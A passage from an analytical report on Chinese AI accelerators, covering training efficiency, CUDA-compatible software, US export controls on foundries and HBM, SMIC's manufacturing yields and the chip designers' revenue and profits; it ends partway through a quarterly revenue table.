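| Training run | Chips | Parameters | MFU | Comparison with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pangu Ultra* | 8,192 Huawei Ascend | 135 billion | About 43% before further tuning | – |
| *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* | Thousands of Huawei Ascend | 105 billion to over 1 trillion | – | – |
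| *Qianfan-VL* | Over 5,000 Kunlunxin P800 | Up to 70 billion | – | – |
| *SpikingBrain* | Hundreds of MetaX C550 | 7 billion | 23.4% | 25.8% on the A800 |
| *RoboBrain 2.5* | About 1,000 from Moore Threads | 8 billion | – | Final error within 0.62% |
| Moore Threads' own run | About 10,000 MTT S5000 | 236 billion | Over 40% | Error within 0.6% over the first 30,000 steps |
| Zhai and colleagues | 12,288 from an unnamed maker | 1.04 trillion | 35% | – |

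Nvidia's customers report a wide range of MFU. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) gives 56% for training on H100s, while *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% on B300s, or 18% including the warm-up after restarts. Much of the difference arises because Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks (experts). This saves arithmetic but requires more communication. The Chinese runs fall within the same range.

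MFU measures how well engineers use a chip, so a slow chip can score as high as a fast one. Each chip in Zhai and colleagues' cluster did 168 trillion useful operations a second, or 35% of its peak of 480 trillion. Each B300 in the Beam run did about 470 trillion at a much lower MFU, so the Chinese cluster would need 2.8 chips to match each B300.

The SpikingBrain run provides the most informative comparison because the researchers trained the same model with the same settings on MetaX chips and Nvidia's A800. Each MetaX chip processed 1,558 tokens a second, or about 65 trillion operations a second at six operations per parameter per token. The A800 performed about 80 trillion, 25.8% of its peak of 312 trillion, so the MetaX chip was roughly a fifth slower than what is essentially a 2020 design.

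There is also good evidence that models trained on Chinese chips turn out as well as those trained on Nvidia's. The RoboBrain researchers trained one version of their model on Moore Threads chips and another on Nvidia's, then tested both on five benchmarks. The Moore Threads version scored up to 1.5 points lower on three and up to 1.3 points higher on the other two, and both versions averaged 75.82. The Moore Threads chips evidently did the arithmetic accurately enough for a model of this size.

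Reports of failures are harder to find, and companies have little reason to publish them. The MetaX cluster ran for more than two weeks without interruption. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 300 H100s would run for about a week between interruptions, so MetaX's chips did well. But a run on a few hundred chips is weak evidence of how 10,000 would behave, and DeepSeek's reported failures with Huawei's chips in 2025 suggest that the larger runs did not always go smoothly.

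Zhai and colleagues describe one kind of crash. In 2.9% of training steps, the model sent some of its experts up to 2.6 times the average load. The chips handling those experts could run out of memory, which stopped the whole training run. Restarting took 284 seconds, about as long as 16 normal steps.

In a test on 512 chips, training reached an MFU of 30.0% between crashes when engineers left little spare memory, and 24.6% when they left more. If every memory overload caused a crash, restarts would add about 46 steps' worth of time to every 100 steps, reducing the faster setting's MFU to about 20.5%. The BaGuaLu-2 software avoids this tradeoff by adjusting memory use at each step, which made training 13% to 14% faster than with earlier systems. A chip with the H200's 141 gigabytes of memory would have much more room for such overloads.

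Some of these runs were smaller than the number of chips suggests. Baidu started from existing models in the Llama and Qwen families, so other companies had already done most of the training. Moore Threads trained its 236-billion-parameter model on more than 25 trillion tokens, according to TechNode (2026). If the model uses 21 billion parameters per token, as DeepSeek's model of that size does, the run took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's V3, finished in December 2024, took about the same number of operations on a fifth as many chips.

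### Running CUDA programs on other chips

AI programs rely on kernels, small pieces of code that thousands of GPU cores run at once. Programmers can write their own in CUDA or use ready-made ones from its libraries, such as cuBLAS for matrix multiplication.

Moore Threads built MUSA to mirror CUDA part by part. CUDA's function for reserving GPU memory, cudaMalloc, becomes musaMalloc, and Nvidia's libraries have Moore Threads equivalents. The company's MUSIFY tool replaces the CUDA names in a program's source code with the MUSA ones, and a compiler then turns the converted code into instructions for Moore Threads' chips. Developers who write only in PyTorch can install a plug-in and often need to change little more than the device name. MetaX's MACA works on the same principle.

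Moore Threads says this cuts weeks of work to hours at almost no cost. That may be true for simple programs, but the tool can't translate everything. It needs source code, and companies distribute some CUDA software only in compiled form. Programmers write some of the fastest kernels partly in PTX, a lower-level language for Nvidia's chips, and must rewrite those parts by hand. Even a kernel that translates correctly may run slowly, because its author chose the size of each block of work to suit Nvidia's memory and cores.

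Translated software also tends to lag behind the original. The SpikingBrain researchers had to use older software versions on MetaX's chips for compatibility, which may explain part of the difference from the A800. New model designs add to the work, because each may need kernels that no library contains yet. *MusaCoder* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers who mostly or all work at Moore Threads, describes the manual work of moving and tuning such operations as a major challenge. Moore Threads is less frank about this on its product page.

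The chipmakers' engineers do much of this work for popular models. Moore Threads has adapted Kimi K3 to the S5000, which required new code for the model's unusual attention mechanism and for sending tokens among its 896 experts. Cambricon has adapted its chips to the GLM, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models, according to Global Times. A customer running one of these models may hardly notice the difference from CUDA, but a laboratory with its own model design can't count on such help.

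Huawei's customers face a different problem, because its software stack, CANN, doesn't imitate CUDA. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes how engineers moved two projects to Ascend chips. One used a language model to judge other models' answers, and the other tested models on medical images. The engineers found the move "far from a recompile" and listed many failures, workarounds and hard limits. They traced the problems to the chip, its compiler, its library of operations and Huawei's inference plug-in, and found little about them in the documentation. They consider CANN one of the most mature alternatives to CUDA, so smaller makers' software may have just as many faults. The paper covers only two projects, so it can't show how common such problems are.

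AI models that write kernels could reduce this work. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) gave language models 45 working CUDA operations and asked for fast MACA versions. All the models reliably produced correct code and differed mainly in how fast it ran. The task was fairly easy, however, because the operations included activation functions, normalisation, pooling and loss functions, but not matrix multiplication or attention, which account for most of the computation in a language model.

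Cheng and colleagues set a harder task, in which the model sees only a PyTorch description and must write the kernel from scratch. Early versions of their model wrote almost no correct kernels for convolution, an operation common in image processing. The team then trained the model on Moore Threads GPUs, using a system that compiles each kernel, runs it, checks the result and measures its speed. The system also penalises the model for calling a ready-made PyTorch function instead of writing its own code. The finished 27-billion-parameter model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on KernelBench, a standard test of kernel writing, and on a version of the test for MUSA.

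If such tools keep improving, Nvidia will benefit less from the large library of existing CUDA code. CUDA's developer community will be harder for rivals to match. Jiemian News' *Moore Threads unveils next-generation GPU architecture in first post-IPO appearance* puts the number of CUDA developers at roughly five million, about six times as many as Moore Threads claims for MUSA. When a CUDA program fails, another developer has usually met the same error and written about it.

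### More chips instead of faster ones

Chinese companies make up for slower chips by linking more of them. A "supernode" joins many chips with links fast enough for them to work almost as one machine. Nearly every major computing company at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 showed one, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). Moore Threads' C256 links 256 GPUs in two racks. Alibaba sells a server with 128 M890 chips, but its switch chip connects only 64 of them at full speed, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba's T-Head Launches AI Chip With Triple the Computing Performance*. For the V900, Alibaba promises full-speed links among more than a thousand chips.

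Peddie reports in *Huawei's Ascend 950 AI processor* that Huawei's Atlas 950 supernode has 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips, against 72 GPUs in Nvidia's GB300 rack. With 114 times as many chips, the supernode would do about 25 times as much 8-bit arithmetic. Huawei also plans to join 64 of these supernodes into a cluster of more than 520,000 chips. Converge Digest gives the cluster's 8-bit speed as 524 quintillion operations a second, but this is exactly the sum of the chips' individual speeds, and a real program would reach only a fraction of it.

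Larger clusters also waste more time. Engineers often divide a model into stages and pass small batches of data from one group of chips to the next, as on an assembly line. The later stages are idle while the line fills, and the earlier ones while it empties. With *p* stages and *m* batches, the idle share of the time is:

(p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

With 8 stages and 32 batches, chips are idle 18% of the time. If engineers double the chips by adding a second assembly line but keep the total data per step the same, each line gets 16 batches and the idle share rises to 30%. Huawei's engineers faced this problem with Pangu Ultra and reached their 43% by dividing each stage into smaller pieces and balancing the work among them.

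Large clusters of slower chips also use a lot of electricity. Huawei's earlier supernode, the CloudMatrix 384, has 384 Ascend 910C chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that it did about 1.7 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's GB200 rack of 72 GPUs while using 3.9 times as much power. Each operation therefore took about 2.3 times as much energy.

For the newer chips, the comparison depends on the task. The Atlas 350 uses 600 watts, about 1.5 times as much as the H20. If its 8-bit speed is half its 4-bit speed, it does 1.3 trillion operations a second per watt, against 0.7 trillion for the H20 and about 4 trillion for the B300, which makes it more efficient than the H20 at reading prompts. But the H20 has more than four times as much memory bandwidth per watt, so it is far more efficient at writing answers.

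Huawei's planned cluster would have about half a million 950DT chips. If each used 600 watts, like the Atlas 350, the chips alone would need roughly 315 megawatts. Some 116,000 Nvidia B300s could do the same amount of arithmetic on about 130 megawatts. At 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity for Huawei's chips would cost around 650 million yuan a year. Even at 50,000 yuan each, the chips themselves would cost about 26 billion yuan, so Huawei's customers can probably afford the electricity if Huawei can get enough chips made.

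## Who manufactures the chips, and what limits output?

TSMC in Taiwan used to make the most advanced chips for most Chinese AI chip designers. US rules ended this in steps between 2022 and November 2026, and the designers now depend mainly on SMIC, which wastes more silicon than TSMC does. China's own supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is probably even tighter than its supply of advanced processors, and more spending can't quickly end either shortage.

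### How the designers lost TSMC

Biren ran into trouble first. TSMC made its BR100, a 7-nanometre chip that Biren presented in August 2022. In October, two weeks after the first US rule on AI chips, Bloomberg reported that TSMC had suspended production for Biren while it checked whether the chip exceeded the new limits. The Financial Times reported in November that Biren and Alibaba were redesigning their chips to run slower and stay within the limits.

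Biren could no longer avoid US export controls by slowing its chip design after 17 October 2023, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put it and Moore Threads on the Entity List. *Entity List Additions* (2023) names 13 companies, including three Moore Threads companies and seven with Biren in their names. BIS argued that advanced chips could help China develop weapons of mass destruction and surveillance systems. It presumes it will refuse any application for a licence to supply the listed companies.

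The listing affects foundries in Taiwan through a designation called "footnote 4", which extends the licence requirement to many foreign goods made with American technology or equipment. All advanced foundries use such equipment. They therefore need a licence to send chips to the listed companies, as Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* explains. The requirement covers Moore Threads' gaming chips as well as its AI accelerators. The government committee that manages the list can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

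MetaX and Enflame were not among the 13 companies and could still order chips that stayed within the US performance limits. Reuters reported in June 2024 that both had sent TSMC designs for less powerful chips in late 2023.

This arrangement relied on designers telling foundries the truth. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a processor made by TSMC, although US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC had made a matching chip for Sophgo, a Chinese designer, and stopped supplying the company. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, later estimated that Huawei had obtained more than two million such processors through intermediaries.

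The US government then ordered TSMC to stop sending Chinese customers AI chips made with 7-nanometre or more advanced processes, starting on 11 November 2024, according to Reuters. MetaX's original foundry halted orders for the C500 the same month.

### The foundry due diligence rule

In January 2025 BIS stopped letting foundries rely on a chip's designer to say whether the chip was restricted. A foundry must now presume that a chip is a restricted data-centre AI chip if it processes data and is made on a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process. The foundry needs a licence to send such a chip to China unless it can overcome that presumption.

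The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why the older safeguards failed. In 2023 BIS told foundries to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, but it later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could also have another company combine separate dies, the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer, in one package. Contracts could stop a foundry from studying the design files, and even with the files it might struggle to judge a chip's performance.

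BIS therefore chose measures that manufacturers can check themselves, namely the production process and the number of transistors. They estimate the number by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit in a square millimetre. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits about 91 million, so the rule's basic limit of 30 billion corresponds to:

30,000 ÷ 91 = 330 square millimetres

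Nvidia's A100, also a 7-nanometre chip, has 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres. The limit therefore allowed phone processors and small inference chips, but not a rival to the H200. It applies to all the dies in a package combined, so designers can't avoid it by splitting a large chip into smaller dies. A chip without HBM may have up to 35 billion transistors from 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

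A foundry can also overcome the presumption if BIS has approved the chip's designer. BIS's initial lists named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple, and 24 approved packaging companies. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China can't join either list. BIS argued that such companies might be pressured to give foundries false information.

Designers in Taiwan and many countries friendly to the United States count as "authorised" without individual approval, as long as their foundries report on them every quarter. The US Bureau of Industry and Security planned to make this status temporary from April 2026, but its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. From then on, a company keeps the status for only 180 days after applying for full approval.

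### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a further rule on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Their authorship is notable because the head of BIS had been pressing staff to approve H200 exports to China more quickly.

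The new rule leaves foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome the presumption. The South Korean newspaper Electronic Times' *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026) sets out which ones it closes:

| Way to overcome the presumption | For Chinese designers before 19 November 2026 | For Chinese designers now |
|---|---|---|
| BIS has approved or authorised the designer | Closed | Closed |
| The foundry packages the chip outside China and confirms that it is below the transistor limit | Open | Closed |
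| An approved packaging company confirms that the chip is below the limit | Open | Closed |

A foreign foundry therefore needs a US licence to make even a small chip for a Chinese designer or its overseas subsidiary, if the chip uses a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process. The change has little effect on Biren and Moore Threads, because the Entity List had already cut them off from foreign foundries. It matters more to designers that still had small chips made abroad.

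BIS also closed the second and third ways to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Electronic Times says Chinese investors could set up a front company in Southeast Asia and order AI chips from Taiwanese or South Korean foundries in pieces small enough to pass. Honest designers in these countries now need BIS approval. The newspaper warns that South Korean manufacturers could suffer too, since six of the 24 approved packaging companies are South Korean.

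The rule also limits remote access to US chips. This closes a gap that Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces to 2009, when BIS advised that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent chips located in Malaysia, even if Nvidia was barred from shipping those chips to China.

The licence requirement now applies when a supplier knows that a data centre will exceed the threshold of 12 million TPP for Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster explain that linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several sites. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer after the chips arrive.

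Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS will decide applications case by case. The requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. ByteDance could use this exemption for TikTok's recommendations, but not to train a large language model.

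The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to the five countries named above, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers chips sent there likely to be diverted to China. American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, according to the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). So an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but it still needs a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Alibaba. BIS has threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter export controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

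China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against understandings between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The ministry promised "necessary measures" without naming any.

### What the designers say about their suppliers

Biren, Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame all responded within ten days that they could rely on domestic suppliers, but only Biren said it had already replaced the relevant components and services with domestic or in-house ones. Iluvatar CoreX said it had close partnerships with several domestic suppliers and that production was normal, which doesn't rule out foreign suppliers. Enflame said it was working with domestic partners to develop chips for a domestic supply chain, which suggests that at least some of its products had not yet moved to one.

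According to Zhang, MetaX told investors on 16 November that it was improving its compatibility with local suppliers. Its C600 shows how hard it is to make a fully domestic chip. When MetaX introduced the C600 in 2025, only foreign companies mass-produced the HBM3e memory it uses, so the chip's domestic supply chain probably did not include the memory, at least at first.

Moore Threads' prospectus shows that by June 2025 the company's prepayments to secure supplies were more than twice its 2024 revenue. This tied up cash long before the chips could bring in revenue.

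An industry analyst told Yicai that the new rule makes production schedules harder to predict, even for companies with plenty of orders. The harm will depend on how strictly the United States enforces the rule and how much capacity domestic factories have.

### How SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips

China began trying to build a complete chip industry before the export controls existed. In 2014 the government set a goal of leading the world in every part of the supply chain by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. SMIC's 7-nanometre-class process became widely known in 2023, when TechInsights found a chip made with it in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone.

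Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a wafer. The most advanced foundries use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for the finest layers. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government has not allowed it to ship any to China. SMIC has to use older machines with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength. The narrowest line a machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

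line width = 0.28 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35, so they can print lines 40 nanometres wide. With gaps of the same width, the lines repeat every 80 nanometres. The tightest wiring in TSMC's 7-nanometre process repeats every 40 nanometres, which is too close for a DUV machine to print in one exposure. EUV machines can do so despite their smaller aperture, because their light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

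A foundry with only DUV machines builds up the finest patterns in several rounds of printing, coating and etching. Each round costs money and uses machine time that could go to other wafers. It also raises the risk that dust, uneven etching or a misalignment of a few nanometres will ruin a circuit.

The lack of EUV machines can't fully explain SMIC's problems, because TSMC's first 7-nanometre process, introduced in 2018, didn't use them either. But TSMC had more experience and full support from its equipment suppliers. The United States has restricted SMIC's purchases since putting it on the Entity List in December 2020, and in 2022 it also restricted American engineers from supporting advanced Chinese factories.

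The Financial Times reported in early 2024 that SMIC charged 40% to 50% more than TSMC for advanced wafers and that its yield, the share of dies that work, was less than a third of TSMC's. At 1.4 times the price per wafer and a third as many working dies, each working die costs 4.2 times as much. SMIC has since moved to a denser process, which TechInsights identified in a Huawei phone chip in December 2025. More advanced processes need even more rounds of patterning without EUV, so the new one probably doesn't make large AI chips any cheaper.

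### Why AI chips have low yields

AI processors are unusually large, and a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are scattered at random, the yield is approximately:

yield = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

The processor die in Huawei's Ascend 910C measures about 665 square millimetres. A yield of 20% would mean 0.24 fatal defects per square centimetre. At that defect rate, a phone processor of 107 square millimetres would have a yield of 77%. SMIC can therefore make phone chips quite efficiently with a process that leaves most large AI chips defective.

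Reports on actual yields rely on unnamed sources. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei's yield for the 910C had risen from about 20% to nearly 40% in a year, and that the company was aiming for 60%. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Cambricon's yield for its best chips at SMIC was about 20%. These figures are at least a year old, and SMIC's yields may have improved since.

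Reported yields also may not measure the same thing. Designers can switch off faulty cores and still sell the chip, as Nvidia does with the H100, which uses 132 of its 144 groups of cores. A company that accepts chips with more faulty cores reports a higher yield from the same wafers.

Smaller dies can reduce the waste. Cutting a 665-square-millimetre design into two equal dies would raise the yield from 20% to about 45% at the same defect rate. A wafer would then provide enough good dies for about 39 complete processors instead of 16. However, the packaging would be more complicated, and the connections between the two halves would be slower.

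### Sharing capacity with Huawei

CSIS and SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that SMIC would be able to process close to 50,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of that year. SMIC doesn't publish the figure. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026, and that Huawei was its largest customer for the process.

Huawei needs these wafers for phones as well as AI chips, and its size and importance to the government probably give it an advantage in securing them. Cambricon, MetaX, Biren and others compete for what remains, so even a designer with a good chip and a full order book may be unable to increase its sales. The Financial Times also reported that factories dedicated to Huawei were due to open in late 2025 and 2026. If they work well, they should free capacity at SMIC for the smaller designers.

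SMIC's revenue rose 6.1% in the third quarter of 2026 to a record $3.19 billion, according to Zhang. That gives little sign of a sudden jump in output, but most of SMIC's business is in older chips, and changes in their prices and volumes could hide faster growth in advanced wafers.

### High-bandwidth memory

The United States began restricting HBM exports to China in December 2024 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024). Suppliers need a licence to export any stack that transfers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of its area, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). An early HBM2 stack from 2016 already exceeds that limit. It transfers 256 gigabytes a second and covers about 92 square millimetres,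 or about 2.8 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. Newer stacks exceed the limit by far more.

Chinese companies bought large amounts of high-bandwidth memory before the US restricted its sale to China. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that they had obtained 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung. Each Ascend 910C uses eight, so that is enough for about 1.6 million chips.

CXMT is China's best hope for replacing imported high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Trade journalists reported in 2025 that it had sent samples of HBM3 to customers including Huawei and planned to start mass production in 2026. SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3 in 2022. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make about two million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C chips.

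HBM is difficult to make because one bad layer can spoil a whole stack. The manufacturer drills thousands of holes through each memory die, fills them with metal to form vertical wires, and then thins, stacks and bonds the dies. If each layer in an eight-layer stack succeeds 98% of the time, 85% of the stacks work, but if each layer succeeds 95% of the time, only 66% do.

The foundry due diligence rule also made it harder for Chinese memory makers to buy equipment. BIS widened its definition of advanced memory to include dies with more than 3,000 vertical wires (through-silicon vias). Restrictions on American equipment and engineers therefore apply to more of the factories that could make HBM.

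CXMT has plenty of money to invest. Its revenue reached 118.7 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, seven times as much as a year earlier, and its chief executive, Cao Kanyu, credited higher output and rising memory prices. But the shortage behind those prices makes switching to HBM less attractive, because CXMT can't use the wafers it spends learning to make HBM for products that already sell at high prices. Micron has said that HBM3e takes about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory for the same number of gigabytes.

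Huawei has developed its own high-bandwidth memory for its Ascend 950 chips but has not said who manufactures it. Other designers can use ordinary memory instead, which has much lower bandwidth.

### Packaging

An AI chip is harder to package than a phone processor because fine wiring connects its processor to its memory stacks. TSMC's version of this packaging, called CoWoS, has at times limited even Nvidia's output.

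SJ Semiconductor, which began as a joint venture between SMIC and the packaging company JCET, leads this business in mainland China. In its 2025 prospectus, it said it earned about 85% of mainland revenue from this type of packaging in 2024. Chip designers therefore had few alternatives if its lines were full. JCET and Tongfu Microelectronics have been expanding in the same field.

Packaging mistakes are expensive because they destroy parts that already worked. A chip with two processor dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory has ten parts to attach. If each attachment succeeds 99% of the time, about 10% of finished packages fail, and the manufacturer loses the scarce memory along with the processors.

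### From wafers to finished chips

The number of whole dies on a round wafer is roughly:

dies = π × (d ÷ 2)² ÷ S − π × d ÷ √(2 × S)

Here *d* is the wafer's diameter and *S* is the area of one die. The second term subtracts the incomplete dies at the edge. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 80 dies of 665 square millimetres. The table shows what SMIC could make from 10,000 such wafers a month, about a fifth of its estimated advanced capacity at the end of 2025. Each finished chip in the table has two processor dies and eight HBM stacks, like the Ascend 910C.

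| | 20% yield | 40% yield | 60% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good dies per wafer | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| Good dies per month | 160,000 | 320,000 | 480,000 |
| Pairs of dies per month | 80,000 | 160,000 | 240,000 |
| HBM stacks needed per month | 640,000 | 1.28 million | 1.92 million |
| Finished chips per month, if 90% of packages work | 72,000 | 144,000 | 216,000 |

SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to produce two million HBM stacks in 2026, or about 167,000 a month. That would supply the processors from just 2,600 wafers a month at a 20% yield, or 1,300 at 40%. Without stockpiled or imported memory, improving SMIC's yield would mostly produce processors without HBM.

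Shipments also suggest that AI chips use only part of SMIC's advanced capacity. IDC's figures, cited by Zhang, imply that Huawei, T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon together shipped roughly 950,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026. If each accelerator used one or two 665-square-millimetre dies and yields were 20% to 40%, production would have required 5,000 to 20,000 wafers a month. Foreign foundries may have made some of these processors before the rules tightened, so SMIC may have supplied fewer wafers than this.

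Phone chips probably take much of the rest, and the capacity estimates may be too high. Either way, the stock of foreign HBM seems to have sustained China's output. If the accelerators used an average of four stacks each, they consumed 3.8 million in six months. At that rate, 13 million stacks would last less than two years, and Chinese companies have been using them since at least 2025.

### Which limits can money relieve?

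Packaging is the easiest of the three to expand because it requires less advanced equipment than making processors and Chinese companies already do it in volume. SJ Semiconductor planned to raise 4.8 billion yuan in its IPO, mainly for new packaging lines. Such investments can add useful capacity within a year or two.

Money can also add wafers, but more slowly. SMIC can build more lines with DUV machines it already owns or can still buy, and it can replace some American equipment with Chinese models. The AI chip designers can't finance this themselves. Their five IPOs together raised about half of the $7.3 billion that SMIC invested in 2024. Paying SMIC in advance mostly moves a designer ahead of other Chinese customers. China gets more chips only if SMIC uses the money to expand.

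Time and equipment are CXMT's main constraints in making HBM. It has the money, but it still has to improve its yield at each step, and US controls limit the machines it can buy to do so.

Factories in China cannot currently buy an EUV machine at any price. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

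## Where does the revenue come from, and are the companies profitable?

The five new companies sell mainly to data centres, and a few very large orders can make up most of a year's revenue. Their sales have multiplied since 2024, but their profits are still small or unreliable. In the first nine months of 2026, Moore Threads made a profit of 38 million yuan on revenue of 3.29 billion. MetaX made 639 million, more than half of it from one-off items, and Enflame lost 754 million. In the first half of the year, Biren lost 377 million yuan and Iluvatar CoreX reported a profit of 106 million.

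### Results since 2023

Amounts in the tables are in millions of yuan, and a dash marks a missing figure. Biren and Iluvatar CoreX are listed in Hong Kong, where companies need to report only every six months.

| Revenue | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 | First nine months of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | 124 | 438 | 1,506 | 1,736 | 3,289 |
| MetaX | 53 | 743 | 1,644 | 1,324 | 2,824 |
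| Biren | 62 | 337 | About 1,035 | About 1,200 | – |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 289 | 540 | – | 946 | – |
| Enflame | 301 | 722 | About 990 | 1,120 | 2,332 |
| Cambricon | 709 | 1,174 | 6,497 | 5,996 | 9,526 |
| Hygon | 6,012 | 9,162 | – | About 9,100 | 14,955 |

| Net profit or loss | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 | First nine months of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | −1,703 | −1,618 | −1,001 | −12 | 38 |
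| MetaX | −871 | −1,409 | −789 | 612 | 639 |
| Biren | −1,744 | −1,538 | – | −377 | – |
| Iluvatar CoreX | −817 | −892 | – | 106 | – |
| Enflame | −1,665 | −1,510 | – | – | −754 |
| Cambricon | −848 | −452 | 2,059 | 2,311 | 3,715 |
| Hygon | 1,263 | 1,931 | – | About 1,800 | 2,847 |

The nine-month figures come from JRJ's *大幅拉升！国产芯片齐爆发，国产GPU四小龙集体走强* (2026), and the half-year figures for Biren and Iluvatar CoreX from Yicai Global's *China's GPU Sector Advances in First Half* (2026). The 2023 and 2024 figures come from Huajin Securities for MetaX, and from the companies' prospectuses for Biren, Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame.

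Cambricon is much further along than the newcomers. Its revenue for the nine months was larger than that of Moore Threads, MetaX and Enflame combined, and it kept 39% of that revenue as profit. According to Cambricon's annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026), 1.77 billion of the company's 2.06 billion yuan profit for 2025 came from its ordinary business. The board proposed paying about 630 million yuan in dividends. Alibaba's T-Head is larger than any of the five, with annual revenue above 10 billion yuan.

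The newcomers' losses have shrunk mainly because revenue has grown much faster than research spending. Moore Threads spent 1.33 billion yuan on research in 2023, 1.36 billion in 2024 and 1.31 billion in 2025, while its revenue grew twelvefold. Research spending therefore fell from 1,076% of revenue to 87%. The company records all of this spending as an expense in the year it occurs. Accounting rules let companies spread some development costs over later years, which would have made its losses look smaller.

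| | Gross margin, 2024 | Research spending, 2024 | Research spending, first half of 2026 | Share of first-half revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | 71% | 1,359 | 769 | 44% |
| MetaX | 53% | 901 | 525 | 40% |
| Biren | 53% | 827 | 804 | About 67% |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 49% | 773 | 559 | 59% |
| Enflame | – | 1,312 | – | – |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after a company has paid for making its products. Moore Threads' margin fell to 66% in 2025 and 57% in the first half of 2026, when the company made a gross profit of 989 million yuan, as Global Times reported. Cambricon's was 54.81% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Huatai Securities' *Inventory Levels on the Rise, Focus on New Product Iterations* (2026), and 58.69% in the third quarter of 2026. Moore Threads' margin, once unusually high, is now ordinary for a Chinese AI chip designer.

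A lower margin means the company has to sell more to break even. At its first-half pace, Moore Threads will spend about 1.54 billion yuan on research in 2026. Sales and administration cost another 620 million in 2025. If these stay the same, the revenue it needs is roughly:

(1.54 + 0.62) ÷ 0.57 = 3.8 billion yuan a year

That is 950 million a quarter. Moore Threads had more revenue than this in the second quarter of 2026 but still made a small loss, so the true break-even figure is probably a little higher.

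### Did Moore Threads' revenue triple in 2025?

Moore Threads' revenue did more than triple in 2025. In January 2026 the company published a forecast, *2025年年度业绩预告* (2026), of 1.45 to 1.52 billion yuan, which became the headline of Caixin's *Moore Threads Projects 2025 Revenue to More Than Triple* (2026). The audited result in Moore Threads' *2025年年度报告* (2026), its annual report, was within that range:

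1,505.5 ÷ 438.5 = 3.43

The company reports this as 243% growth, which means 3.43 times the earlier figure, not 2.43 times. Its revenue includes 19 million yuan from side business such as selling surplus materials, but excluding such income from both years hardly changes the ratio.

But the growth was very uneven. Almost half of the year's revenue came in the last three months, after a third quarter in which the company sold almost nothing. MetaX also had a weak third quarter.

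| Quarter | Moore Threads' revenue | Moore Threads' net result | MetaX's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | 289 | −112 | 320 |
| Second, 2025 | 413 | −158 | 594 |
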